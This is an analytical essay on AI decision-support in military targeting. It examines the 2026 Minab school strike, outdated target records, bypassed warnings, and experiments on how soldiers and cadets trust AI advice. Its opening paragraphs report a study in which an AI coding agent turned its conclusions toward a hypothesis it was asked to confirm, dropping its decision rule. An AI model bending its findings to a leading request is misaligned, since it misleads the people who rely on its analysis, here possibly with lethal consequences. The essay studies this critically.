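*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) shows how strongly a leading request can affect a model's conclusions. Researchers had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly analyse data on immigration and support for social policy. When the prompt explicitly asked the agent to confirm the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting it rose from 10% to 90%, while its numerical estimates barely changed. The agent had left out the rule for deciding what counted as support. A commander who asks a model to confirm that a compound is a depot might similarly get a wrong conclusion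 drawn from correct facts.

In the same study, the agents' verdicts did not shift when the researchers only gave them the outlook of someone opposed to immigration, whereas human analysts with such a bias had skewed their estimates from the same data. However, more capable models may still be sensitive to leading requests. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) warns that choosing models by how often they reach the right answer may favour ones that change their answers under pressure.

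*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) agrees that a person in the loop can create false security but doesn't treat all offloading as a fault. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch more safely than they can. Kahn wants armed forces to use testing and training to work out which tasks to hand over. But the aircraft's sensors directly measure the physical conditions of a launch, while no sensor measures what a compound is used for.

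### The case for a machine that looks for objections

Supporters reasonably reply that people already skip most of the checking. The German soldiers had 25 minutes for 50 articles, or 30 seconds each, and real collections are far larger. Georgetown Security Studies Review quotes the US standard for intelligence analysis, which requires analysts to use "all relevant information available" and assess plausible alternatives, but no one can do that by hand for a thousand targets a day.

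A model could search every file for evidence against the draft. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an article in the newsletter gwaipa, describes REASON, a similar programme that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2023 to point analysts to information they have overlooked, including evidence against their view, and to gaps in their logic. In the invented example, an analyst could ask for every document about those coordinates under any name, with its date, and could well find the flour that way.

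Dover also raises the possibility of training a model on a country's language, literature and schooling so that it responds as someone from there might. Such a model could suggest innocent reasons for behaviour that foreigners see as hostile, but it could also repeat stereotypes from its training data.

Both sides could be describing the same software, because its effect depends on whether anyone asks for contrary evidence and whether the software can reach it. At Minab, for example, a search of the target database would have missed the 2019 warning. One anonymous official told Vincent that staff were ordered to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. They could satisfy that order by having a model polish the prose. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) uses a more informative measure, which is how often people ask an assistant to interpret and compare evidence rather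 than only retrieve facts.

Objections also take time to check. If a model raises five objections to each of 1,000 targets in a day, and a person needs five minutes to check each objection, the work takes about 417 hours, or nearly 21 hours for each member of a 20-person cell. Commanders could add people or strike more slowly. They could also let the model choose which objections people check, but then they would be relying on its judgment again.

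## The Minab school strike and the Iran war, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US commanders had about 1,000 targets to check on that first day of the war, so their staff couldn't spend long on any of them. That morning, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and the US targeting database still listed it as military.

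People have blamed the strike on AI, analysts, staff cuts and hurried commanders. Some of these explanations imply that a longer review would have saved the school, while others imply that reviewers could have studied the file for a week and found nothing wrong.

### Thirteen thousand targets in a month

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but nobody had to review targets at that speed because planners had drawn up lists for the opening strikes beforehand.

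US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). After the first day, the pace fell to about 400 targets a day, close to Israel's rate in the first five weeks of its war in Gaza. Israel separately reported hitting 3,400 targets in Iran.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds, and that processes that used to take hours or even days could now take seconds. He said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he did not say how long a person spent on each target or how many targets reviewers turned down.

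Two people familiar with the software told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations and made it harder for Iran to strike back. Striking sooner has real military value against missile launchers, because it gives them less time to fire, but much less value against a building that has stood in the same place for years. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

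### From naval base to school

The building's entry in the targeting database was not updated to reflect changes at the site. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The site also lost its nearby watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, a sports field marked out on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

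Analysts had several chances to correct the record. A letter from 25 senators dated 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026) summarised press reports that one analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and that others had later reviewed the site without updating the database. CNN reported on 7 July that commanders had also bypassed warnings about old data. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, is the fullest account of the CNN report.

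| Date | At the site | In US records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the base | Probably on a target list already | 袁; The Washington Post |
| 2015–2016 | A wall separates it from the base, and new entrances open | No known change | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | No known change | The Washington Post |
| 2019 | The building appears to be a school | An analyst notes this in a tool with no link to the targeting database | U.S. Senate |
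| After 2019 | More walls separate a clinic from the base in 2022 | Analysts review the site several times, but nobody updates the database | The Washington Post; U.S. Senate |
| December 2025 | A satellite image shows people playing in the yard | The entry is still military | 袁; The New York Times |
| Early 2026 | The school is in use | Warnings say that data on Iranian targets need updating, and commanders go ahead | 袁 |

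The database belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. For this entry, that was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post. According to The New York Times, the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a priority. An entry for a minor naval site could easily go years without attention.

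People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the DIA had sent Central Command data that labeled the building a military target. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the building the officers meant to hit, which makes this a case of misread context.

Other anonymous sources describe the label differently. One told The Washington Post that the approved target was a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area and wasn't sure whether the military had mistaken the school for the depot or had aimed at the depot and missed. A miss would be a different kind of error from the one in the preliminary findings. The factory label may refer to a workshop for furniture and household appliances that an Iranian news agency, quoted by Airwars (2026), lists in the same complex, but nobody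 has confirmed the connection.

### The strike and the death toll

The school began calling parents to collect their children about an hour after the war began. Many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. A surviving teacher said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and a second less than a minute later. The provincial governor gave the time as 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post that he was waiting at the front door at about 11:20 when the attack began, so the later time is more likely. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school.

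President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. A video verified by The New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and Iran has no Tomahawks. The preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible.

Published death tolls differ, partly because the blasts left many bodies that families and doctors could not identify at first. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the early Iranian figures. CNN's first report on the cause, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, gives another set of figures, taken from state media.

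| Who counted | Killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | At least 110 | Amnesty International |
| Iranian state media, March | At least 182 | 168 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Iranian state media, by 11 March | At least 175 | Not given exactly | The Washington Post |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils | Airwars |
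| Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157 | 123 | Airwars |

The last two counts are the most reliable. Airwars identified all 157 people by name and looked for sources independent of the prosecutor. Iranian officials had earlier given 168 as the total, so the figure of 168 children is probably that total misreported as the number of children. The early count of at least 110 children also contains a mistake, because its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. News reports often call the school a girls' school, but boys had classes on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

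### Did Maven recommend the school?

Nobody has publicly established that AI suggested the Minab school as a target. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If that is right, the school may have been among them, but the figure is not evidence that it was.

Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the error probably came from a common human mistake. A former senior defence official said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and it isn't clear whether the school was one of them.

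*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the fullest case that the software was not to blame. Former officials told Albergotti that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have chosen this base in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The age of the record is consistent with this, since it dates from before 2016 and is older than Maven.

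Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. That depends on what data the military gives it. Software that compared images from 2013 and 2025 might well have detected the new wall and sports field. With only the target database, software would have repeated the wrong label and could have ranked the building highly as part of a naval base.

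Maven could therefore have played a part without proposing the school as a target. It may have carried the old entry into a new target list, assigned it a priority or shown it to a planner. The preliminary findings don't rule out any of these, but they make it unlikely that an algorithm itself misidentified the school as a naval building, which some early commentary assumed.

Israel's role is also unclear. Many US targets came from Israeli intelligence, according to two people familiar with the planning. The Israeli military said it had checked several times and found no connection to the strike.

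### The investigation nobody has published

The military assesses a strike in up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that these stages indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts usually review all the relevant images and intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that commanders had not ordered this review by early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

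A US official said the third stage was omitted because an independent investigation had replaced it. The Pentagon had assigned that investigation to a general from outside Central Command. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead at the same time. The source suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an awkward finding, because in 2025 a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director had later lost his job.

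The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with people involved in the strike, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

The senators demanded the full report and a public version by 20 July. That month, Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December. The public explanation of the strike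 therefore rests mainly on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency or blame another.

### Trust in a machine or trust in a record

Automation bias would explain the strike if Maven had recommended the school and a person had approved it without checking because they trusted the software. The public evidence for this is weak, consisting of Maven's general role in the campaign and the fact that someone approved a target that should have been rejected after a basic check. The public doesn't know who approved the target, what was on their screen or how long they took.

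A reviewer could also have made an omission error by assuming the software would have flagged an old record. This explanation holds only if the reviewer's screen showed no warning. CNN's sources describe warnings in the underlying databases, but it is unclear whether everyone who handled the target saw them.

People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA gave NATO the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. The planners trusted another agency's work, much as an officer aboard the Vincennes trusted his colleagues' reports.

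Something similar probably happened at Central Command. Its officers are supposed to check what the DIA sends them and, when the data are old, consult recent satellite images. If they believed the DIA had already checked recent images, they would have had little reason to look again, and spending longer on the same file would not have changed their minds.

### The 2019 note and the later reviews

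The disconnected databases explain part of the failure. A search across both systems would have found the 2019 note, which more time with the target file could not have turned up.

Linking the databases might not have been enough, though. According to the press reports the senators cite, analysts looked at the site several more times after 2019. It isn't known whether any of them recognised the school. Any who did also failed to get the targeting database changed. If none did, a link would have shown planners one analyst's doubt alongside several reviews that raised no objection, and a busy planner might reasonably have sided with the majority.

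The school was also easy to find outside the military's systems. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes years of online material, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But a reviewer who started from the building would have had to connect it with the school's name. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school was in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the force the naval unit belonged to. It was one of more than 30 schools with that name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state bodies. A hurried searcher could have taken those ties as support for the military label.

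Accounts differ on how visible the change was from above. Albergotti calls it subtle, but The New York Times describes painted walls and a sports field, which sound fairly obvious. Journalists looked at the images after the strike, when they already knew the building was a school, so their task was much easier than that of an analyst scanning an entire base. But an analyst who compared an image from 2013 with one from 2025 would have seen at least a new wall and new entrances, and either was a reason to ask what the building was for.

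Albergotti's sources say people normally look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare images in detail. The software is good at finding small changes, but it is run only if someone already suspects a change. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison at Minab.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

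CNN's July report describes clues beyond the 2019 note, which considerably weakens any excuse for the reviewers at Central Command. According to three anonymous sources, MIDB, the military's long-standing target database, and MARS, its intended replacement, both carried notices that the information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the warnings were repeated and that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Common Dreams quotes CNN's wording that commanders "bypassed warnings".

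Two of the sources said that senior commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. All the accounts come from CNN's sources, so the number of articles doesn't make the claim stronger. The Pentagon has not published the warnings. Still, the sources name specific databases, and their account fits the preliminary finding about old data, so it is more likely than not to be broadly true.

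This explanation differs from automation bias because the software seems to have given sound advice that people overrode. Algorithm aversion is also the wrong term, since they may not have disliked the advice for coming from a machine. By CNN's account, they overrode it because they wanted the targets.

The usefulness of the warnings depended on how specific they were. If a notice appeared on nearly every Iranian target, commanders could tell from it that some unknown share of the list was wrong, but not whether the school's entry was. People also tend to stop noticing a warning that appears everywhere. If the notice appeared only on the oldest records, it was much more useful for identifying errors, and ignoring it is harder to defend. The accounts refer both to Iranian targets in general and to individual records ten years out of date, so it is unclear from them how widely the notice appeared.

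Such a warning would have shown a reviewer within seconds that the record might be wrong, but even a week with the same file would not have revealed a school. The warning was useful only if somebody then looked at a new image, and the people who could have ordered that decided to go ahead. Whether this breached their legal duty to take precautions is a separate question from why it happened.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

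Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff before the war. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he worked there. He said that under Hegseth the office shrank sharply, lost its budget and stopped updating the list. Captain Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to this work, but would not give a number.

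More than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all speaking anonymously, told ProPublica that Trump and his aides had also loosened other restraints, letting lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force and widening the categories of permitted targets. Such changes would leave fewer civilian-harm specialists with more targets to review, but they do not show that a particular specialist would have caught the problem with this target.

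The dates limit how much the cuts can explain. When Trump's second administration began in January 2025, the database had been wrong for about nine years and the analyst's note was more than five years old. The larger staff of those years had missed the school too. Still, the cuts may have removed one of the last chances to notice it. An office still updating the no-strike list could have added the school in 2025, and the conflict with the target list might then have stopped the strike. This is far from certain, because the list had been out of date for so long.

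A shortage of intelligence analysts has somewhat better support as a cause. Many DIA analysts worked within Central Command, but a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them. More analysts would have helped if commanders had told them to compare old entries with new images, but analysts who only read the existing files would still have approved the building.

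### Haste before the war began

Haste is the explanation with the most direct evidence. CNN's sources said that senior Pentagon officials kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts therefore updated the most urgent files first. According to 袁, these covered mobile threats such as missile launchers and aircraft, and analysts left many lower-priority files unchanged, including the one for the school.

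This order of priority made sense for protecting US troops, who were in more danger from a launcher than from an old naval building, but it was poor for protecting civilians, because the neglected files described fixed sites where people might have moved in since the last update. Commanders could have limited the danger by leaving those sites alone until somebody had checked them, but they struck one on the first morning.

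The United States had also chosen when to start the war, and the planners of this strike had weeks, compared with minutes at most for the captain of the Vincennes. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, and the Israeli military said that the two countries had spent thousands of hours identifying sites. In a letter of 24 July, Kaine (2026), one of those senators, describes the school as part of preselected lists of verified targets.

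AI may have added to the pressure indirectly. Commanders who know that software can assemble a target list in seconds may demand more targets and expect them sooner, but finding out what a building is used for still takes as long as before. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as intended and that the people behind it might be unable to keep up. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the Pentagon would have asked for fewer targets without Maven.

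As an invented example, suppose that 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets had old files, and that an analyst needed half an hour to compare each site with a recent satellite image and search for its address online. The work would take 300 hours, or 15 hours each for 20 analysts. The DIA and the agency that supplies satellite images have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands like Central Command. Even if none of them were free, commanders could have struck the 400 targets with current files first and checked the others over the following days. The delay would have had a military disadvantage, because Iran could have moved boats, weapons and people out of some of those sites, but a naval building would still have been there at the end of the week.

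## Experiments on how soldiers treat AI advice, 2024–2026

The public record can't show whether the people who approved the Minab strike trusted software too much. Experiments can test for excessive trust more directly, because researchers decide what participants see and know which advice is wrong. They can also give another group the same advice and say it came from a human analyst. Several teams have run such experiments with soldiers or cadets, who followed the machine, distrusted it or ignored it, depending on the study.

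### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They asked people whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person made ten identifications, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. Researchers later used this design at West Point.

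In most rounds an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested, but they chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in about 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, when the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

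The curve is of limited use because changing an answer isn't a mistake when the advice is right. The figure for the most knowledgeable people also depends on a small group, since only 25 participants fully answered both of the survey's questions about AI. The result for people who had done badly in practice is more useful. Only about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with almost 70% among those with the most.

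A bigger problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, or 53%, when tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so it makes sense that people who got every practice round right followed the AI less often (18% of the time) than people who got none right (over 25%). Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair stand-in because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, but an army would not give that job to someone who scored 53%.

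### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

The main analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture and a printed guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three features that distinguished the aircraft was completely hidden.

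| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | The same rounds |
| Predicted rate of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice (870 in total) |

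The cadets' 3.9% and 8.3% describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of their 516 rounds, or 3.9%. About half of the advice was wrong, so they could have done this in only about 258 rounds, which raises the rate to 7.8%, close to the model's 8.3%. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0%. The higher figures are the better guide to how people respond to wrong advice because they exclude rounds where the advice was right.

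The 44.4% is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean they refused almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who were good at the task.

The likely explanation is that many of the 229 cadets had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their analysis includes 516 rounds, and there would have been only about 524 with any AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four-ninths of them).

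If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, the advice matched their first answer in about 199 of the 229 cases. The other 30 or so were real rejections, out of roughly 59 cases in which correct advice contradicted a wrong answer. Rejecting half of all useful corrections would still be a serious fault. But this is a rough estimate, and these 30 cadets may have been confident in their own answers rather than suspicious of a machine.

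The same problem arises when the AI's advice is wrong. Suppose a cadet mistakes an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, the AI makes the same mistake, and the cadet keeps the wrong answer. The analysis would count this as correctly rejecting bad advice because the cadet didn't switch answers. The 8.3% therefore doesn't mean that cadets caught the other 91.7% of the AI's mistakes.

The difference between cadets and civilians is better supported, because it remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They think military education and training with AI may explain it, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey. The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, when more people had seen chatbots make mistakes.

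The cadets responded more to claims about testing than to whether the adviser was an AI or a human. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. They switched in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had heard, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. An officer could make a similar mistake by trusting a target file because the software had passed a test of recognising vehicles.

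### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), the study with the most military participants, found distrust of AI advice. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They built a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants assessed intelligence that either AI or human analysts had provided about proposed targets (University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*).

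In one experiment, soldiers were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the experiment found no evidence of automation bias. Legal and ethical scholars often claim that soldiers defer to AI, and he complains that repeating this claim risks making it conventional wisdom without evidence. He cautions that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

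The experiments are good evidence against the belief that soldiers generally find a target more convincing because a computer proposed it. The participants came from an army that had used such software in a war, and they far outnumbered those in the other military studies.

These experiments are much weaker evidence that human approval stops mistakes, because comparing two sources shows which one people prefer, not whether they examine either properly. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers approve 95% of the wrong targets sent by human analysts and 85% of those sent by software. These officers are warier of software, but they still catch only 15% of its errors.

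The participants' caution could be read as algorithm aversion or as good sense. If the human and AI intelligence were equally reliable, treating them differently was unreasonable. But an officer who has heard that a targeting system is often wrong has good reason to hold it to a higher standard, especially when a mistake would kill many civilians.

People may also behave differently in a war than in an experiment. The paper mentions reports that officers in Gaza approved some targets in 20 seconds. A commenter on Schneier's post asked whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The experimental results and the reports about Gaza could both be accurate, because an officer may distrust software in a survey and still approve its targets quickly when hundreds are waiting.

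According to another reader's summary, men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, the outcome depends on who the reviewer is as well as which software is used, and an army at war is likely to have many reviewers who feel vengeful.

### Did explanations make approvals more accurate?

One of the two Israeli experiments gave participants more information about the intelligence behind each proposal. The second reader describes this information as three points of source data. With it, participants no longer treated human and AI intelligence differently. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

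These results show how willing people were to approve strikes. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's article reports that explanations made people better at telling sound strikes from mistaken ones, and a higher approval rate could mean better or worse judgment. In the invented example below, officers consider 100 AI recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

| Situation | Sound strikes approved (of 80) | Wrong strikes approved (of 20) | Total approved | Catch rate |
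|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 | 40% |
| Explanation makes every proposal more convincing | 60 | 15 | 75 | 25% |
| Explanation helps officers tell them apart | 70 | 5 | 75 | 75% |

Both kinds of explanation raise approvals from 60 to 75, but one lets through three more wrong strikes than before, while the other stops seven more. A researcher who counted only approvals could not tell the two kinds apart. The experiments on language models in civilian settings are a reason to worry, because explanations made people in them rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

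The effect probably depends on what the explanation contains. Telling an officer that a building stands in a naval compound and appears on a list of naval buildings makes an outdated record more persuasive. Adding that the newest image behind the label is from 2013 gives the officer a reason to ask for a newer one. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same wrong target and showing only half of them the image's date.

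### Labels on video in Australia

In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. They could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first.

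Some clips had boxes with correct or incorrect labels, like those of object-recognition software, and others had none. After accounting for other differences between clips, Dobos and colleagues found that the labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

This could mean that the trainees didn't need help. If the model is a standard logit, the published estimates imply that trainees with sharp video chose correctly about 95% of the time in the clips where the stranger carried a gun or a phone. That left little room for labels to improve their choices.

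The other clips, which showed a stranger coming out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, are more worrying. The same calculation implies that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, meaning they shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label could have helped a lot, but there was no sign that it did. With so few trainees, though, the experiment could have missed an improvement to nearly 40% accuracy on the camera clips.

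Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. The researchers also suggest that people prefer to rely on what they can see for themselves. That preference protects them from false labels, but it doesn't help when they have misjudged the scene and need a label to correct the mistake.

### Civilians who followed random advice

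The strongest evidence of deference comes from civilians. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

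The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online. In those rounds, they were much less accurate after hearing the advice than before.

| Experiment | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 135 people | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Online, 423 people | 65.0% | 41.3% |

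The participants took the task seriously. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and participants were less willing to reverse a judgment that a target was civilian than a judgment that it was an enemy. The robot had also told them that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

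However, the participants had very little to weigh against the robot's opinion. Before hearing it, they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who then changed their answers to match the robot's had been less confident than those who didn't. They also never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military identification and recommend repeating the work with soldiers. The result shows how readily people trust an unfamiliar machine when they are unsure, but not how often trained analysts would.

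### Advice about how many civilians may die

Reviewers also decide how much civilian harm to accept, and software could influence that decision even if they identify every target correctly. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied this with 62 US military cadets. The cadets had worked for three months with either a humanlike robot or a human adviser on tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets in a simulated command centre.

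The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. Sacrificing all the soldiers meant about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians meant about 4 million. They could also choose one of three compromises between these extremes. After each cadet made a first choice, they received written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

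About half of the cadets (30 of 62) changed their choice, and the rate was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (48.8%) or a human (47.6%). Their adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more people would die overall. Of the 30 who had changed, 28 changed again. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, and only one ended up less protective.

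Few cadets said they simply obeyed. Some who had worked with the robot rejected its authority, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet as a group, the cadets with the robot moved as far as those with a human adviser, so stated distrust of machines is a poor guide to how much machines influence people.

The experiment had no right answer, and every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering. Still, the experiment suggests that a system could shift a commander's view of acceptable harm by recommending one option before the other.

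### Does time pressure increase deference?

The evidence is mixed on whether hurried people agree with a machine more often. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about three to four percentage points. Those rounds combined shorter time limits with hidden parts of the aircraft, so the hidden parts may have caused the increase, not the time pressure. The increase was also slightly larger for human advisers than for AI. People who are unsure seem to rely more on advice, whether it comes from a human or a machine.

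Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists separated the effect of time pressure from that of difficulty more clearly. Harmful reversals were no more frequent under a time limit, but the pathologists gave more weight to the AI's estimate, almost as much as to their own first estimate. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

The AI also reduced how much overall accuracy the experts lost when they hurried to estimate tumour cells. Commanders could reasonably see this as a reason to use such software when time is short. But the benefit depends on the AI being right more often than a rushed expert, as it was in that task, and it may not be when the task is deciding what a building is for.

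Earlier studies also disagree about how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which time limits increased people's reliance on it, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less when time was short. One possible reason for the decrease is that reading a recommendation takes time, and a person with two seconds left may find it quicker to act on a first impression.

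Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to answer, and they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so the reversals are hard to blame on haste. They had seen the images too briefly to be sure of the symbols, and they could not use the extra time to see them again. Extra time helps mainly when people can use it to look at something new.

### Why the results differ

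The studies conflict less once each group's chance to check the advice is taken into account.

| Study | Participants | What they could check | Response to AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | A picture and a guide | Rarely followed wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Intelligence supplied with the proposal | Approved fewer strikes than on human advice, until they saw more detail |
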